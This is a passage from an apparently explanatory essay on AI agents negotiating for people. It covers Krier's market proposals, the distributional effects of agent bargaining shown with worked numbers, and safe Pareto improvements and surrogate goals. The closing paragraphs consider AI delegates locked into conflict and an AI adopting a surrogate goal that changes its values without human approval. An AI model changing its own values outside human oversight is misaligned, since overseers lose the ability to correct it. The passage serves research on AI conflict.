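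In one of his examples, agents negotiate over the use of a street, so no official has to decide in advance which journeys matter. The agent of a parent whose child has asthma sets a high price for diesel trucks to use it. A truck's agent compares that price with the cost of another route, and either pays the residents or sends the truck the other way. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach a hospital, the other agents drop their prices at once.

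Wealth still affects the prices when bargaining is easy. Suppose A has 90 units and B has 10, they live on different streets, and the fumes would harm them equally. Using either street would save a trucking company 5 units. With the logarithmic model and a harm of 0.1, A wants about 9.5 units to accept the fumes and B wants about 1.05. If residents have a right to clean air, the company avoids A's street and pays B to use the other. If trucks have the right of way, A would pay up to 8.6 units to keep the truck away, so A and the company make a deal, but B would pay only 0.95, which is too little. The truck uses B's street under either rule, but B is paid only if residents have the right to clean air.

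Krier anticipates the objection about inequality. He expects agents to become so cheap that rich and poor will use equally good ones, much as a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's. Until then, governments could issue vouchers for agents, as they provide public defenders. Ten thousand poor residents could also instantly form a coalition to negotiate with a factory. These measures would help B bargain skilfully and stop the factory from playing residents off against each other. But B's honest price would still be 1.05 units, and a coalition of people like B would ask for about a ninth as much as a coalition of people like A.

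He also suggests giving everyone a basic allocation of computing credits or "agent wealth" to spend as they like. If B could use it in bargaining, a large enough allocation would change the result, but B would need about 47 units in total before refusing the truck's 5. An allocation that large would have the same effect as ordinary redistribution.

Krier's last answer is to settle some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of prices. He leaves commercial decisions such as delivery routes to the market, so B's street would stay in the market unless voters decided otherwise. He acknowledges that somebody must also choose the starting rights, which affect who ends up richer and which deals people make. He would begin with the rights that centuries of law have produced and let democratic politics revise them. That is practical, but it gives existing property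 the same advantage it had in Buchanan's scheme.

Krier's proposals for dealing with people who hold out for too much also affect distribution. One would tax homeowners who block a development on the value they claim for their property. At 2 per cent, a claim of $10 million would cost $200,000 a year. A rich owner who exaggerates can pay that more easily than a poor owner who sincerely can't bear to leave. Another proposal lets residents enter their lowest acceptable prices privately and makes the developer a single offer. Krier says that honesty is then each resident's best policy. But if everyone has to accept the same payment, the resident with the highest price sets that payment and can sometimes gain by overstating their price.

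A reader on the Cosmos Institute website, which published the essay, doubted that agents would be equal, because a rich person's more powerful agent might cheat the payment system and agents could differ in ability more than people do. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter by economists on AI agents in digital markets, also says that the benefits to users depend on how capable their agents are. Researchers are already working on such agents. In a programme thesis for Britain's ARIA, Obadia (2026) describes agents that would faithfully represent their users in negotiating and checking agreements.

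### Making conflict cheaper without changing the terms

Agents may still fail to agree. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between powerful AIs, gives the example of two AIs that each commit a successor to demanding 60 per cent of some resource before either can see what the other has done. Neither successor can back down, so they fight.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage in 2022, which they called a *safe Pareto improvement*. It is a change to how the parties bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as their original strategies would have, whatever those strategies were. Let p be the parties' original strategies and f(p) the changed ones. The change is safe if

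uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p) for every party i and every p that they might have used.

The baseline here is a way of bargaining rather than a set of holdings. The parties don't have to agree on what a fair division would be.

Suppose A and B send AI delegates to divide 100 units. A is stronger, and A's delegate always demands 80. B's delegate accepts 20 three times out of four and otherwise demands 50. When the demands clash, a war destroys everything. The delegates then agree to keep making the same demands but replace the war with a limited contest that wastes only half the resources.

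| | If B accepts | If the demands clash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original strategies | (80, 20) | (0, 0) | (60, 15) |
| After the change | (80, 20) | (40, 10) | (70, 17.5) |

A and B both gain, as they would at any frequency of conflict above zero. If they never clashed, nothing would change. But A still gets four times as much as B in every outcome where anything is left.

The unequal terms survive because the delegates cannot change their demands. Suppose B's delegate thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that A would back down and accept an equal split. Holding out is then worth 15 units on average if failure to agree means war, so B's delegate accepts 20. It is worth 22 if failure means the limited contest, so B's delegate refuses. If B is right about the odds, A can then expect only 43 units instead of 80, and would do better to reject the change from war to the limited contest.

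The Center therefore expects parties to agree only if taking part gives nobody a reason to demand more. It considers the exact form of this condition an open question. In the earlier example, a public fund that improved B's fallback also gave B a larger share. A safe Pareto improvement of this kind reduces the harm that B suffers in a conflict without giving B a larger share.

Another version uses a *surrogate goal*. A potential victim of blackmail gives its AI the goal of protecting something worthless, such as a digital token, and has it give in to threats against the token as readily as to threats against people. A blackmailer then has reason to threaten the token. If the AI refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, only the token is lost, which is a great improvement if the alternative is mass killing. If the AI gives in, the blackmailer collects as much as before, so blackmail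 is no less profitable.

The Center thinks advanced AIs would probably discover such methods, but might by then have made commitments that rule them out. For example, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. The AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if a war had left no humans to ask. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse commitments of this kind. Its researchers have found that most models reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.
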